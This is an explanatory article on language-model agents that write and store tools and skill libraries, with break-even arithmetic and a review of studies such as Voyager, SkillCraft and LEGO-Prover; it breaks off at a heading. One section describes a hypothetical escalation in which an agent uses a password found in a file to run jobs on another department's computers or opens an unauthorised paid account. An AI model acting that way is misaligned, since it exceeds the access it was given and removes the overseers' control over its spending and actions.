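# Language-model agents that write tools and skill libraries to avoid repeated work

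## What counts as an agent investing effort in a tool

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task by taking actions, seeing the results and deciding what to do next. Some agents write small programs and procedures as they work and save them to reuse later. Developers like this because it can save money. An agent that does this may be planning ahead, as people usually are when they spend an hour today to save ten next month. But the software around an agent often includes an instruction to write and save reusable code, and the agent may follow it without weighing whether the effort is worthwhile. Telling the two cases apart takes some arithmetic and a clear idea of what behaviour would count as evidence.

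### Fifty spreadsheets

An agent might have to summarise fifty spreadsheets of monthly sales, one for each branch of a shop chain, all with the same columns. The model inside the agent only takes in text and produces text. It can output a request for a file, but other software has to fetch it. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, notes that a model on its own has no memory between calls.

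That other software is the harness. It gives the model its instructions, carries out the model's requests, returns the results and determines when to stop. Definitions of the term still vary. Hugging Face separates the harness from the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions, while *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) includes all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains state and resumes work. The broader definition suits the question of who decided to write a tool, because an instruction to write one comes from outside the model wherever the developers put it.

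The agent can handle the spreadsheets one at a time. It opens one, reads the rows, works out the totals, writes a paragraph, and starts on the next. Each step is a new call to the model, and *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each call takes in the instructions and the whole history so far. Providers charge for what the model reads and writes by the token, which is a short word or piece of a word, so they charge for the early spreadsheets again while the agent works on the later ones.

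The agent can instead write a script that opens all fifty files, adds up the columns and prints the totals. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommends this kind of approach. Its post *Code execution with MCP*, about the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems), gives the example of a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, which code can filter so that the model reads only five. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives a simpler example. Sorting a list by generating tokens costs far more than running a sorting algorithm, and the algorithm gives the same answer every time.

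A tool is any function or program that an agent can call. The function that opens a file, which the harness supplied, and the script, which the agent wrote, are both tools. A skill is a stored procedure for a kind of task, written as code, instructions or both. Agent Skills describes an open format in which a skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts. The agent makes a skill if it saves its script with a note that the script suits the monthly branch files. A skill library is a store of skills for later tasks. Reuse means calling a stored tool or skill again, for example on another spreadsheet or next month's batch. Running a script once and throwing it away is not reuse.

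In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) found the word "skill" used for six different kinds of thing, including changes to a model's own weights. Li also distinguishes skills from tools by their history, so the same Python function is a tool if somebody else supplies and maintains it, and a skill if the agent proposes, revises and maintains it. For measuring effort, it is enough to use the looser definition, which counts any script the agent can call as a tool.

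### Effort and the break-even rule

Effort is the amount of tokens, model calls, actions, time or money an agent uses on a task. One measure can fall while another does not. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently read, so the bill can fall while the token count stays the same. Twenty copies of an agent working in parallel finish sooner than one but may use more tokens. A claim that a tool "saves effort" is therefore incomplete without a stated measure.

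Effort here means the resources that the work uses, not the Claude setting of the same name. Anthropic describes that setting, which the user controls, as a way to control how many tokens Claude uses on a response. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that the level affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks and how far it gets before asking the user something.

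Suppose a task costs m0 without the tool and m1 with it, and making the tool costs k. Over N tasks the agent spends N × m0 if it never makes the tool, and k + N × m1 if it does. The tool pays when the second sum is smaller:

k + N × m1 < N × m0, or N × (m0 − m1) > k.

Dividing k by the effort saved per task gives the break-even count, the number of reuses after which the tool has saved more effort than it took to make. Ni and colleagues state the same inequality for skills that an agent has turned into programs, assuming that the effort per use stays fixed.

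Some invented numbers will help. Say that a spreadsheet costs 6,000 tokens by hand, that the script takes 42,000 tokens to write and test, and that with the script each spreadsheet costs 1,000 tokens, mostly for the written summary. The saving is 5,000 tokens a time, 42,000 divided by 5,000 is 8.4, and so the script pays from the ninth spreadsheet on. Over all fifty the agent spends 92,000 tokens instead of 300,000. (Real counts can be much lower; Ni and colleagues measured between one and two reuses, in dollars, for their own system.)

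Assuming a fixed number of tokens per use is fair if the agent starts a fresh conversation for each spreadsheet. In one long conversation, it underestimates the tokens needed without a script. If every finished spreadsheet leaves 2,000 tokens in the history, and the model reads that history only once for each later spreadsheet, the rereading adds up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49), or 2,450,000 tokens. That is about eight times the original 300,000. Discounts for repeated text lower the price of rereading, but m0 still rises with N, so it takes fewer spreadsheets to justify writing the script.

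Other corrections run against the tool. Scripts fail, for instance when one branch has renamed a column. Let q be the chance of failure on any one use, and r the cost of noticing the failure and recovering from it; after a failure the agent must also do the job by hand, at m0. Let f be the cost of finding the right script and reading how to call it, and M the cost of keeping it in repair over its life. The rule becomes

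N × (m0 − m1 − f − q × (m0 + r)) > k + M.

With a failure rate of one in ten, 2,000 tokens for recovery, 500 for finding and 10,000 for upkeep, the example changes like this:

| | Simple rule | With failure, finding and upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost (tokens) | 42,000 | 52,000 |
| Saving per spreadsheet | 5,000 | 3,700 |
| Spreadsheets needed before it pays | 9 | 15 |
| Net saving over fifty | 208,000 | 133,000 |

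If the script fails more than about 56% of the time, the saving per spreadsheet is negative, and no number of repeats will justify writing it. The attempt may also produce no working script, and an agent that expects this half the time needs twice as many repeats to justify k. Some failures go uncounted because a script can print a wrong total without an error message, and whoever relies on the summary then bears the consequences.

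Finding a skill can take many more tokens than the 500 counted here. In the format that Anthropic describes, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, whether or not they are relevant to the task. A 100-token description loaded in a thousand unrelated conversations uses 100,000 tokens, which is most of the 133,000 that the script saved. Li adds that choosing the right skill gets harder as a library grows, since at some point new entries add distractors faster than they add usefulness. Skills also go stale when tasks, models or other software change. Whoever writes a skill in advance does the work before anyone knows whether it will matter, so N, which determines whether the effort was worthwhile, is usually a guess. The fifty spreadsheets are an unusually easy case because the request includes the number.

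### How people decide whether to automate

People face the same choice when they decide whether to write a macro or do the task by hand. Alan Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* (2002) models how they decide. The model, called attention investment, defines attention as concentration added up over time and uses four quantities. Cost is the attention needed to get the work done. Investment is attention spent towards a reward. Pay-off is the resulting reduction in future cost. Risk is the probability that no pay-off comes, or that the attempt creates extra work.

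Blackwell's model closely matches the break-even rule. His investment is k, his pay-off is the saving over the N later tasks, and his risk covers both scripts that never work and scripts that fail on some uses. He also includes prospecting, which the simple rule leaves out. Prospecting is the attention spent finding out which course is worth taking, and it draws on the same limited supply as the work.

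Blackwell built the model into a computer simulation of a person correcting a repeated misspelling in a document. The simulated user can fix each instance by hand or set up a search-and-replace, which may change the wrong words or miss capitalized instances. It starts without a count of the instances, so it first scans some text and checks the scrollbar to see how long the document is. It may switch methods partway through if the work takes more effort than expected. In a short document, it may never use search-and-replace because correcting by hand takes so little effort. Blackwell also gives the everyday example of a person who stays up late to press "record" because learning to program the video recorder is a bother and might not work.

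*Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions*, an earlier paper by Blackwell and Green, describes one of the two men stopping halfway through dialling a number on an unfamiliar telephone. He estimates N by asking himself whether he will often ring that number from there, and if so, he puts off the call and learns to program the quick-dial button. Blackwell and Green also note the irony that abstraction often creates extra work in an attempt to save work, and that when groups build software, the person who benefits is often not the one who did the work.

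This last point bears on agents. A person who writes a macro saves their own attention. An agent's tokens appear on somebody else's bill, and the run that benefits from a stored skill may begin long after the run that wrote it has ended. So the human model cannot simply carry over as an account of motive. It does help in another way. Blackwell meant it to cover unconscious choices as well as deliberate ones, and he thought that a choice which looks irrational to an expert could be reasonable given that user's experience. What identifies an investor on this view is that the choice shifts when the costs, the expected repeats or the risks shift, and an observer can check for that in an agent without knowing what, if anything, the agent wants. (People's estimates are far from perfect either: Blackwell et al., in *How do we program the home?*, went on to study the biases in them.)

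### Four conditions for an effort-saving investment

An agent's tool-writing counts as an effort-saving investment if the agent could have chosen not to do it and spent resources on it up front. The agent must also do it more when it expects more repeats and when saving effort matters more.

Agents vary in how freely they choose to write tools. Some harnesses order the model to save every working script, so the resulting library reflects the designer's choice. Others only list a "save skill" function among the tools or include an example of a saved skill in the instructions, which is a clear hint, but the agent can decline. Tool-writing is unprompted when no instruction, example or harness feature encourages it. To count as an investment, the tool must also be optional for finishing the job. If the spreadsheets are too large for the model to read, it has to write a script, and doing so shows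 competence at most.

The effort up front matters because writing a script is often the easiest way to do a task even once. With a 10,000-row spreadsheet, writing ten lines of code may take fewer tokens than reading the rows. An agent that writes the code for this reason has only chosen the method that takes less effort now. It has invested only if it put more effort into the present task than it needed to, for instance by making the script general, testing it on odd cases, or writing a note so that a later run can find it.

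An agent that invests effort in a tool, rather than writing one out of habit, takes into account how often the task will repeat. Models learn from a lot of code, so one might write a script whether the folder holds three files or fifty. On the invented numbers, an agent that was investing would work through three spreadsheets by hand and write a script for fifty. The switch may not come at exactly nine, because the agent can only guess k before it starts. A clearer sign would be an agent that saves its script when the user says the same request will come every month, but not when the user says it is a one-off.

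The condition about more expensive effort is the easiest to get wrong. If the price of every token doubles, both sides of the break-even rule double, and the script still saves money from the ninth spreadsheet on. But the amount at stake grows, so an agent with some fixed reason against making a tool, such as the delay or the danger of a silent error, would accept that drawback in more cases and should write more tools. A test can also make only the manual work more expensive, say by charging for every file the agent opens by hand, which lowers the break-even count. A tight cap on total tokens can reduce tool-writing, since an agent with 30,000 tokens left cannot spend 42,000 on a script, however much it would save. Turning down Anthropic's effort setting is no substitute for any of these changes, because that tells the model to do less work without making work more expensive.

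I would give this condition the most weight, but settings rarely change how heavily effort is penalized without changing other things too. It still does something the other conditions can't.

An agent may write scripts because code is more reliable than reading rows one by one. Fifty spreadsheets offer more chances for a mistake than three, so an agent that wants accuracy could pass the test of repeats. But wanting accuracy would not make it write more scripts when tokens cost more. None of the four conditions requires the model to find work unpleasant or to write out a calculation.

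### Five steps from saving effort to acquiring resources

Saving a script is very different from gathering money or computing power, but there are intermediate steps between the two, and the spreadsheets can show them.

1. The agent writes a script for this task. The script saves work on the fifty files and goes when the task ends.
2. The agent stores the tool. Next month's run finds it in the library and starts from there. Anthropic describes agents that save working code as functions for later use, and in its post on skills the company hopes for agents that will create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.
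3. The agent sets up an automation that runs without it, such as a scheduled job that summarises each spreadsheet as it arrives. The cost in tokens drops to almost nothing. So does supervision, because the job carries on after the conversation is over and repeats any mistake until somebody notices.
4. The agent spends an allotted budget on more capacity. Its user has given it fifty dollars for the job, and it rents a faster machine or pays for extra copies of itself.
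5. The agent gains resources beyond the allotment. It finds a password in one of the files and runs the job on another department's computers, or it opens a paid account that nobody authorised.

The break-even rule applies at every stage. Renting a machine or obtaining someone else's password takes money or effort at first and makes later jobs easier. The rule doesn't distinguish between the two because it doesn't include permission. An agent that meets all four conditions when it writes scripts and stores tools has therefore shown that it responds to the effort involved, but not whether it would respect a limit that blocked an easier way of working. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether saving effort would push an agent toward or away from acquiring resources, since resources make later work easier but acquiring them also takes work.

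## The case that agents save repeated work by keeping what they write

Most people who build skill libraries for agents think that once an agent has worked out how to do a job, it should store the solution as code and run that code when the job comes up again. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *MUSE-Autoskill* that a skill turns repeated work from open-ended reasoning into "a shorter procedure call". In their system, from ByteDance, the agent tests its skills, repairs them and keeps notes on how each one has performed.

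Supporters argue that stored code can save more than the break-even rule accounts for, because the rule covers only one tool at a time, written and used by the same model. A cheap model may be able to run a tool that only an expensive model could write. Skills can also call other skills, so a new one may take less work to write when the library is already large.

### A strong model makes the tool and a cheap one uses it

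Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the economic argument most clearly in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. They had GPT-4, the stronger model, make the tools and GPT-3.5 Turbo use them. At the time, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Making a tool took three steps. First, GPT-4 read three worked examples of a task and wrote a general Python function to solve them. If the function crashed, the harness added the error message to the conversation and GPT-4 tried again, up to three times. Second, GPT-4 turned three new examples into tests, each calling the function with the details of one question. If a test failed, GPT-4 could correct the call but not the function. Third, the system bundled the function with the tested calls to show GPT-3.5 Turbo how to turn an English question into a call.

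One of the six tasks gives clues about five objects in a row and asks for their order. GPT-4 wrote a function that checks all 120 possible orders against the clues. GPT-3.5 Turbo then only had to translate each new puzzle's clues into conditions and pass them to the function.

Cai and colleagues tried each task on 240 new questions. The share of correct answers was:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone |
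|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Completing brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Chinese remainder problems | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9% | 100.0% | 55.6% |

With the tool, the cheap model beat the expensive one on four tasks and came within half a point of it on a fifth. The last two rows somewhat overstate the tool's benefit, because there the models working alone had to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

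Cai and colleagues give the cost of answering n questions as O(nc + C) with the tool and O(nC) with GPT-4 alone, where c is the price of a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo and C is the price of a call to GPT-4. O notation shows how the cost grows but ignores constant multiples, such as the number of GPT-4 calls needed to make one tool. If making the tool takes ten GPT-4 calls, all calls are the same length, and C is 15 times c, then 240 questions cost 240c + 150c = 390c with the tool and 3,600c without it. Under these assumptions, the tool is cheaper from the eleventh question on.

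Nearly all of that saving comes from the difference in price between the two models. The paper lists the same cost, O(nC), for GPT-4 with or without its own tool. Giving the tool to GPT-3.5 Turbo costs more than running that model alone, O(nc + C) rather than O(nc), but it improves accuracy enough that the work can be sent to the cheaper model.

The stored solution had to be code. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo reuse reasoning that GPT-4 had written in words rather than code. It scored 36.8% on ordering objects, compared with 66.4% when it was given reasoning examples written by people, and 63.2% on shuffled objects, compared with 99.6% when it used the tool.

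In a real service, questions of different kinds arrive mixed together, so a third model, the dispatcher, keeps a list of existing tools and compares each new request with it. If a tool fits, the dispatcher sends the request and the tool to the cheap model. If none fits, the strong model or a person answers, and the system sets the request aside until it has enough similar ones to make a tool. Cai and colleagues call this a functional cache. It stores a method that works for a whole class of questions, whereas an ordinary cache stores an answer and returns it when somebody asks nearly the same question in nearly the same words. GPT-3.5 Turbo, serving as the dispatcher, picked the right tool 95% of the time and was right 96% of the time about whether a request needed a new one. The tests used only the same six tasks, which are easy to tell apart, so they don't show how well a dispatcher would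 handle hundreds of overlapping tools.

GPT-4 produced a valid tool in 25 of 30 attempts across the six tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 15, succeeding in every attempt at three tasks and none at the other three, where it usually wrote a function that worked only on the examples. Cai and colleagues saw the tool maker use error messages to correct its mistakes at the testing stage in only two of 60 trials.

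The experiment is limited as evidence about agents because the researchers themselves decided that a tool was worth making and supplied 240 questions of each kind to use it on. They also noted that few datasets recorded the recurring jobs people actually give to computers, such as booking flights by email.

### Voyager's library in Minecraft

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) set out to create an agent whose skills would build on one another. Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The game sets no final goal, but each level of tool lets players make the next, from wood through stone and iron to diamond.

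Voyager runs in a loop that starts when GPT-4 proposes a task. The prompt for this step states the overall aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. It also includes an instruction to choose something new that is not yet too hard for the agent. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function to do the task, using the researchers' simple commands for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting.

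The harness runs the function in the game and sends back what happened. For example, a game message may show that the agent needs seven more iron ingots, or an error message may show that GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the agent's state to judge whether the task is done, and suggests a fix if it is not. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

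If the check succeeds, the harness saves the function. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers used to measure how close two texts are in meaning. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness combines this suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, finds the five stored skills whose descriptions are closest to the combined text, and adds their code to GPT-4's prompt so that GPT-4 can call them.

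Wang and colleagues then took the library away and ran the rest of the system as before. They counted prompting iterations, or rounds of the loop, averaged over up to three runs:

| Goal | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (one run in three) | never within 160 |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 | 36 (two runs in three) |
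| Golden sword, new world | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 | 27 |
| Compass, new world | 18 | 26 |

The first four rows fit the idea that a library matters more as it fills up, but with only three runs each, they can't establish it. The iron result varied by 7 rounds in one condition and 11 in the other, about as much as the gap between the two conditions, and the diamond result rests on a single success. Without the library, the agent's discoveries also levelled off late in a run.

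The last four rows are better evidence. For these tests, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it tasks it had not seen, so it kept only its stored skills. The agent with the library succeeded in all twelve runs, and for the sword and the compass the gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of twelve runs with Voyager's skills and in none without them.

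The count of rounds doesn't capture all the work involved, however. The five retrieved skills make each prompt longer, so tokens may have fallen by less than rounds did. The new-world comparison also omits the work of building the library. The three tasks that both versions always completed took about nine fewer rounds each with the library. If building it took a full exploration run of 160 rounds, the library would have to be used on around 19 such tasks to save that many rounds, though counting the whole run against the library is harsh because exploration was also the point of the game. Other parts of the system mattered more for exploration than the library did. Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with random ones cut the number of items discovered by 93%, and removing the check on success cut it by 73%.

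Voyager's prompt for writing code tells GPT-4 that its function "will be reused for building more complex functions" and that it should reuse the programs it can see as much as possible. The harness saves every function that passes the check. Voyager therefore shows how useful a library is to an agent, but GPT-4 never decides whether to keep what it writes.

Even with that instruction, some of the stored skills are oddly narrow. One mines exactly ten blocks of cobbled deepslate, another smelts five pieces of raw iron, and a third catches five fish. However, the smelting skill calls a separate function to craft a furnace if the agent lacks one, and Wang and colleagues wanted skills to build on earlier work in this way.

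### From Minecraft to websites

Websites are more repetitive than Minecraft, since a shop's order pages all look alike. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) stored routines for websites as text. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If the agent succeeded, a model extracts the parts likely to recur, replacing details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product. The agent can also build new routines from earlier ones. On a map site, it first learned to find a place by its name, then used that routine to begin a longer one for finding a place's zip code.

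On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five websites, the agent's success rate was 35.5%, against 23.5% for the best earlier system that did not rely on routines written by people. The agent took 5.9 steps per task, compared with 7.9 for a version of the earlier system that read web pages in the same form but solved only 15.0% of the tasks. The saving of two steps is small, partly because a text routine only guides the agent, which still has to take each action itself. The step count leaves out the extra model calls used to judge each attempt and write the routines.

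Two systems from April 2025 again stored skills as code. In *SkillWeaver* (2025), agents explore a website, practise on it and save Python functions that operate the browser. These functions raised success on WebArena by 25% to 38% in relative terms, and weaker agents gained 40% to 130% from functions that stronger agents had written. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), agents write and verify programs while they work through a series of web tasks. Success rose by 23.5% and efficiency by 15.3%.

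By July 2026, Lin and colleagues had compared their automatic skill system with nine others, in a line of research they trace back to Voyager. Running on GPT-5.5, their agent scored 46.95% on 75 real-world tasks without skills, 53.42% with skills it had made, and 59.67% with skills people had written. So a recent model still does better with a skill library, including one it wrote itself. But a higher score doesn't show that the agent did less work, and most of this research from 2023 to 2026 has focused on success first and treated effort as a secondary measure.

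### SkillCraft

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure effort directly, with a benchmark of 126 tasks in 21 families on subjects such as cocktails, earthquakes, dog breeds and software projects. Each family has three easy tasks, two medium ones and one hard one. An easy task requires three look-ups for each of three items, or nine calls in all. A medium task requires sixteen calls and a hard task twenty-five. The hard cocktail task, for example, requires a menu of five drinks with five kinds of information about each.

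Chen and colleagues included the repetition so that a reusable procedure would save work. The results therefore show what storing skills can save under favourable conditions, but give little evidence of how common those conditions are.

They ran every model in two modes. In the baseline, the agent has only the tools for the task. In Skill Mode it also has four operations:

- `save_skill` stores a piece of Python code with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs.
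- `get_skill` retrieves the code and description of a stored skill.
- `list_skills` shows what is in the library.
- `execute_skill` runs a skill on new inputs.

The agent is meant to look for a suitable skill first. If it finds none, it works through the task with the ordinary tools, then turns the calls that succeeded into a skill with blanks for the parts that change. It can also write a skill directly from the tool descriptions.

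The harness checks the library's skills in three stages. When the agent tries to save code, the harness parses it and rejects invalid Python, identifying the faulty line. If a skill crashes while running, the harness returns the error and the inputs that caused it, so the agent can tell a bug in the code from a wrong input. Finally, if a skill runs without an error but more than half of its output fields hold "Unknown", "None" or zero, the harness rejects it. A skill that fills every field with wrong data would still pass.

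GPT-5.2 solved 109 of the 126 tasks in the baseline and 114 in Skill Mode. Its average use fell from 1.23 million tokens per task to 0.26 million, and its average cost from $1.77 to $0.43. All eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, which date from 2025, used fewer tokens with skills, and each solved at least one more task:

| Model | Tasks solved, baseline | Tasks solved, Skill Mode | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, Skill Mode | Change in tokens |
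|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 109 | 114 | 1.23M | 0.26M | −79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 119 | 121 | 1.36M | 0.40M | −71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108 | 116 | 0.66M | 0.30M | −54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76 | 87 | 1.04M | 0.53M | −49% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 55 | 56 | 0.51M | 0.30M | −42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91 | 108 | 0.78M | 0.48M | −39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 101 | 0.58M | 0.41M | −30% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 117 | 119 | 0.42M | 0.38M | −11% |

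Skills save tokens in two ways. As with the filtered spreadsheet, the code extracts the one line the agent needs from a web page and passes it straight to the next look-up, so the page never enters the conversation. The agent also plans the series of calls once instead of again for each drink, and only this second saving depends on reusing the skill.

The savings also depend on what is measured. With skills, Gemini 3 Pro took 13% more turns and Kimi-K2-Thinking took 24% more, because saving and running a skill adds steps, but both used about half as many tokens. Skills reduced tool calls more on harder tasks, which had more items to process. For GPT-5.2, the reduction in tool calls grew from 38% on easy tasks to 68% on hard ones, while the reduction in cost stayed at 77% or 78% across difficulty levels.

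Chen and colleagues average the token figures only over tasks that a model solved in both modes, to avoid comparing a finished job with an abandoned one. That leaves between 97 and 109 tasks for GPT-5.2 and at most 55 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. It also excludes any run in which an agent used many tokens on a skill and then failed, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did on the hard cocktail task. It tried three times to write a skill, hit a syntax error each time, went back to making the calls one by one, and failed after 1.14 million tokens. Claude wrote one skill, ran it five times without an error, and finished the same task in 213,222 tokens. Chen and colleagues also describe a limit of 1.15 million tokens per task, counting input and output, which is hard to reconcile with baseline averages of 1.23 and 1.36 million.

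### Which models gain most

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from skills. Models whose skills ran reliably tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.65), and models that solved more tasks in the baseline tended to save more turns (0.53). If each of the eight models supplies one data point, a correlation of 0.53 could easily be due to chance.

MiniMax-M2.1 doesn't fit the pattern. It solved 117 tasks in the baseline, more than GPT-5.2, and all of its skills ran successfully, yet it saved only 11% of its tokens because it had used few to begin with. With skills, all eight models used between 0.26 and 0.53 million tokens per task, while their baselines ranged from 0.42 to 1.36 million. Much of the difference in savings therefore comes from how many tokens the models used in the baseline, and a large percentage saving doesn't by itself show that a model is good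 at making tools.

A separate test better supports the link with capability. Four models each wrote skills for eight hard tasks, then used one another's. With Claude's skills, every model completed every task and saved between 54% and 81% of its tokens. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18% saving to a 48% increase. Gemini's skills saved Claude 69% of its tokens but saved Gemini only 15%. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the results agree with Cai and colleagues' 2023 finding that it is worth having a strong model write a tool even if a weaker one will use it.

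Chen and colleagues also tested whether skills from one task help with another, which comes closest to the case of next month's spreadsheets. They let Claude and Gemini build libraries on the easy tasks, froze the libraries, and gave them to the same models for the hard tasks. Claude used 19% fewer tokens than in the baseline, and Gemini used 41% fewer. Gemini also solved 19 of the 21 hard tasks, up from 16. When the models built libraries on the hard tasks and used them on the easy ones, both used 35% fewer tokens.

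These savings exclude the work of making the skills. Even so, Claude's 19% is far below the roughly 77% it saved on hard tasks when it could write skills for the task it was doing. This is probably because a skill that makes three look-ups doesn't cover a job that needs five, and the agents could not change the skills they inherited. In the transfer tests, Claude also saved 76% when it used skills from hard tasks on hard tasks, but each family has only one hard task, so Claude was repeating the same task.

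### Why nested skills did worse

Wang and colleagues expected Voyager's abilities to compound as complex skills called simpler ones. In SkillCraft's standard mode, a skill can call only the original tools, not other skills. Chen and colleagues removed this limit in a third mode, where skills could call other skills up to ten levels deep.

GPT-5.2's success rate dropped from 90% with flat skills to 79%, below the 87% it reached with no skills, and its token use rose from 0.26 to 0.60 million. Claude's success rate stayed at 96%, but its token use rose from 0.40 to 0.63 million. DeepSeek-V3.2 also used more tokens than with flat skills. All three models still used fewer tokens than in the baseline.

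In one failure, a top-level skill was compiling an encyclopedia of dog breeds. It relied on a second skill, which used a third to fetch each breed's profile. For rare breeds, the profile had some empty fields. The second skill crashed when it tried to split an empty temperament field into words, and the top-level skill failed with it. Such failures become more likely as skills build on more skills. If a top-level skill relies on ten others that each work 97% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten will work only about 74% of the time. A bug in an early skill may also go unnoticed until an unusual input arrives, by which time several later skills depend on it. Tracing the fault through the layers then often takes more work than making the calls one by one.

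The skills in this mode mostly ran without errors, in 95% to 99% of cases for some models, but the tasks still failed more often. A library can therefore have a low error rate in the harness's count and still cause tasks to fail. Chen and colleagues recommend shallow libraries of well-tested skills for now. This weakens the case that skills take steadily less work to build as a library grows, although better checks on how skills fit together might change that.

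### What the harness tells the agent

The SkillCraft task descriptions never mention skills, but the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads first) does. It advises the agent to create a skill early for repetitive operations and run it on all the items, and describes this as beneficial for three or more items. Every task in the benchmark has at least three items, so an agent that follows the advice exactly will make a skill every time, without estimating for itself whether one would help.

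Chen and colleagues call this a minimal intervention, because the agent remains free to decline. Claude did decline on an easy task about three breeds of cat, where it made the nine calls directly and used 762,052 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a skill for the same task, but the skill left out two of the fields, and the agent took eight more steps to make repairs and used 1,507,830 tokens in total. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude weighs whether a skill is worth the overhead, which may be true, but one run can't show it. Claude averaged about 399,000 tokens on easy tasks in Skill Mode, so a working skill might well have used fewer tokens here than the direct calls.

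### Single-use scripts

In another comparison, on 48 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues had the agent write a script with all names and values fixed in the code, run it immediately and then throw it away.

| Model and mode | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, baseline | 47 of 48 | 1.72M |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, saved skills | 43 of 48 | 0.34M |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single-use scripts | 46 of 48 | 0.16M |
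| GPT-5.2, baseline | 45 of 48 | 1.18M |
| GPT-5.2, saved skills | 43 of 48 | 0.26M |
| GPT-5.2, single-use scripts | 41 of 48 | 0.06M |

For both models, throwaway scripts used less than half as many tokens as saved skills. GPT-5.2 failed two more tasks with the scripts, but Claude solved three more. Saved skills also lowered success for both models on these 48 tasks, unlike on the full set. An agent that writes a single-use script doesn't have to design inputs for cases it hasn't met, and it can't fill those inputs in wrongly later. Chen and colleagues conclude that making a skill general has its own drawbacks, and that an agent does better with a single-use script when the same pattern is unlikely to recur.

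## The case that the gains do not come from reuse

If an agent does as well with a script it throws away as with one it saves, any gain came from writing the script rather than reusing it. Sceptics think this is common. A system with a library usually differs from its baseline in other ways too. It may make more attempts at each problem, see more error messages or work under more detailed instructions, and any of these can raise its score even if it rarely uses the library. Researchers therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether reuse caused the gain. They also have to count how often the agent calls its stored tools on later tasks, and then test it without the library while changing as little else as possible.

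### Twenty thousand lemmas

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, did both for two systems that solve mathematics problems. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs in Isabelle, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Its two parts run side by side. The prover breaks a problem into smaller statements, or lemmas, that might help, retrieves similar lemmas from a library and attempts a full proof. The evolver tries to prove the lemmas that the prover has requested, and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. LEGO-Prover's developers reported that it was more accurate than earlier systems and said that the growing library let it tackle harder problems.

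Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the developers' published logs, which cover the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. They counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in the solutions to two problems, twice if it appeared in three, and so on. They searched first for the lemma's exact text and then for its name alone, in case the prover had changed a comment or reworded a line.

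LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but the prover received only 1,233 of them in its successful attempts, across 495 solutions. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Six lemma names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A lemma that appears in a single proof may well have helped with that proof, but it saved no work on a second one.

This count could miss some kinds of reuse, such as when the evolver builds new lemmas from old ones or the prover imitates a lemma without copying it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also gave each problem its own library, so nothing learned on one problem could reach another. On 12 randomly chosen problems, with 50 attempts at each and two runs, this version solved only one problem fewer than the full system. Where only the full system succeeded, the lemmas that might have helped were all elementary facts,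 such as that a² is never negative.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think that self-correction explains most of LEGO-Prover's gains. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, the prover adds it to the list of requests, and the evolver tries it again. The system therefore gets extra attempts at the hard step of its current problem, which would help even if no two problems were alike. The count from the logs is better evidence than the test on twelve problems, which is too small to rule out a modest benefit from sharing and, as the researchers acknowledge, offers fewer chances for reuse.

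### Fifteen attempts and a vote

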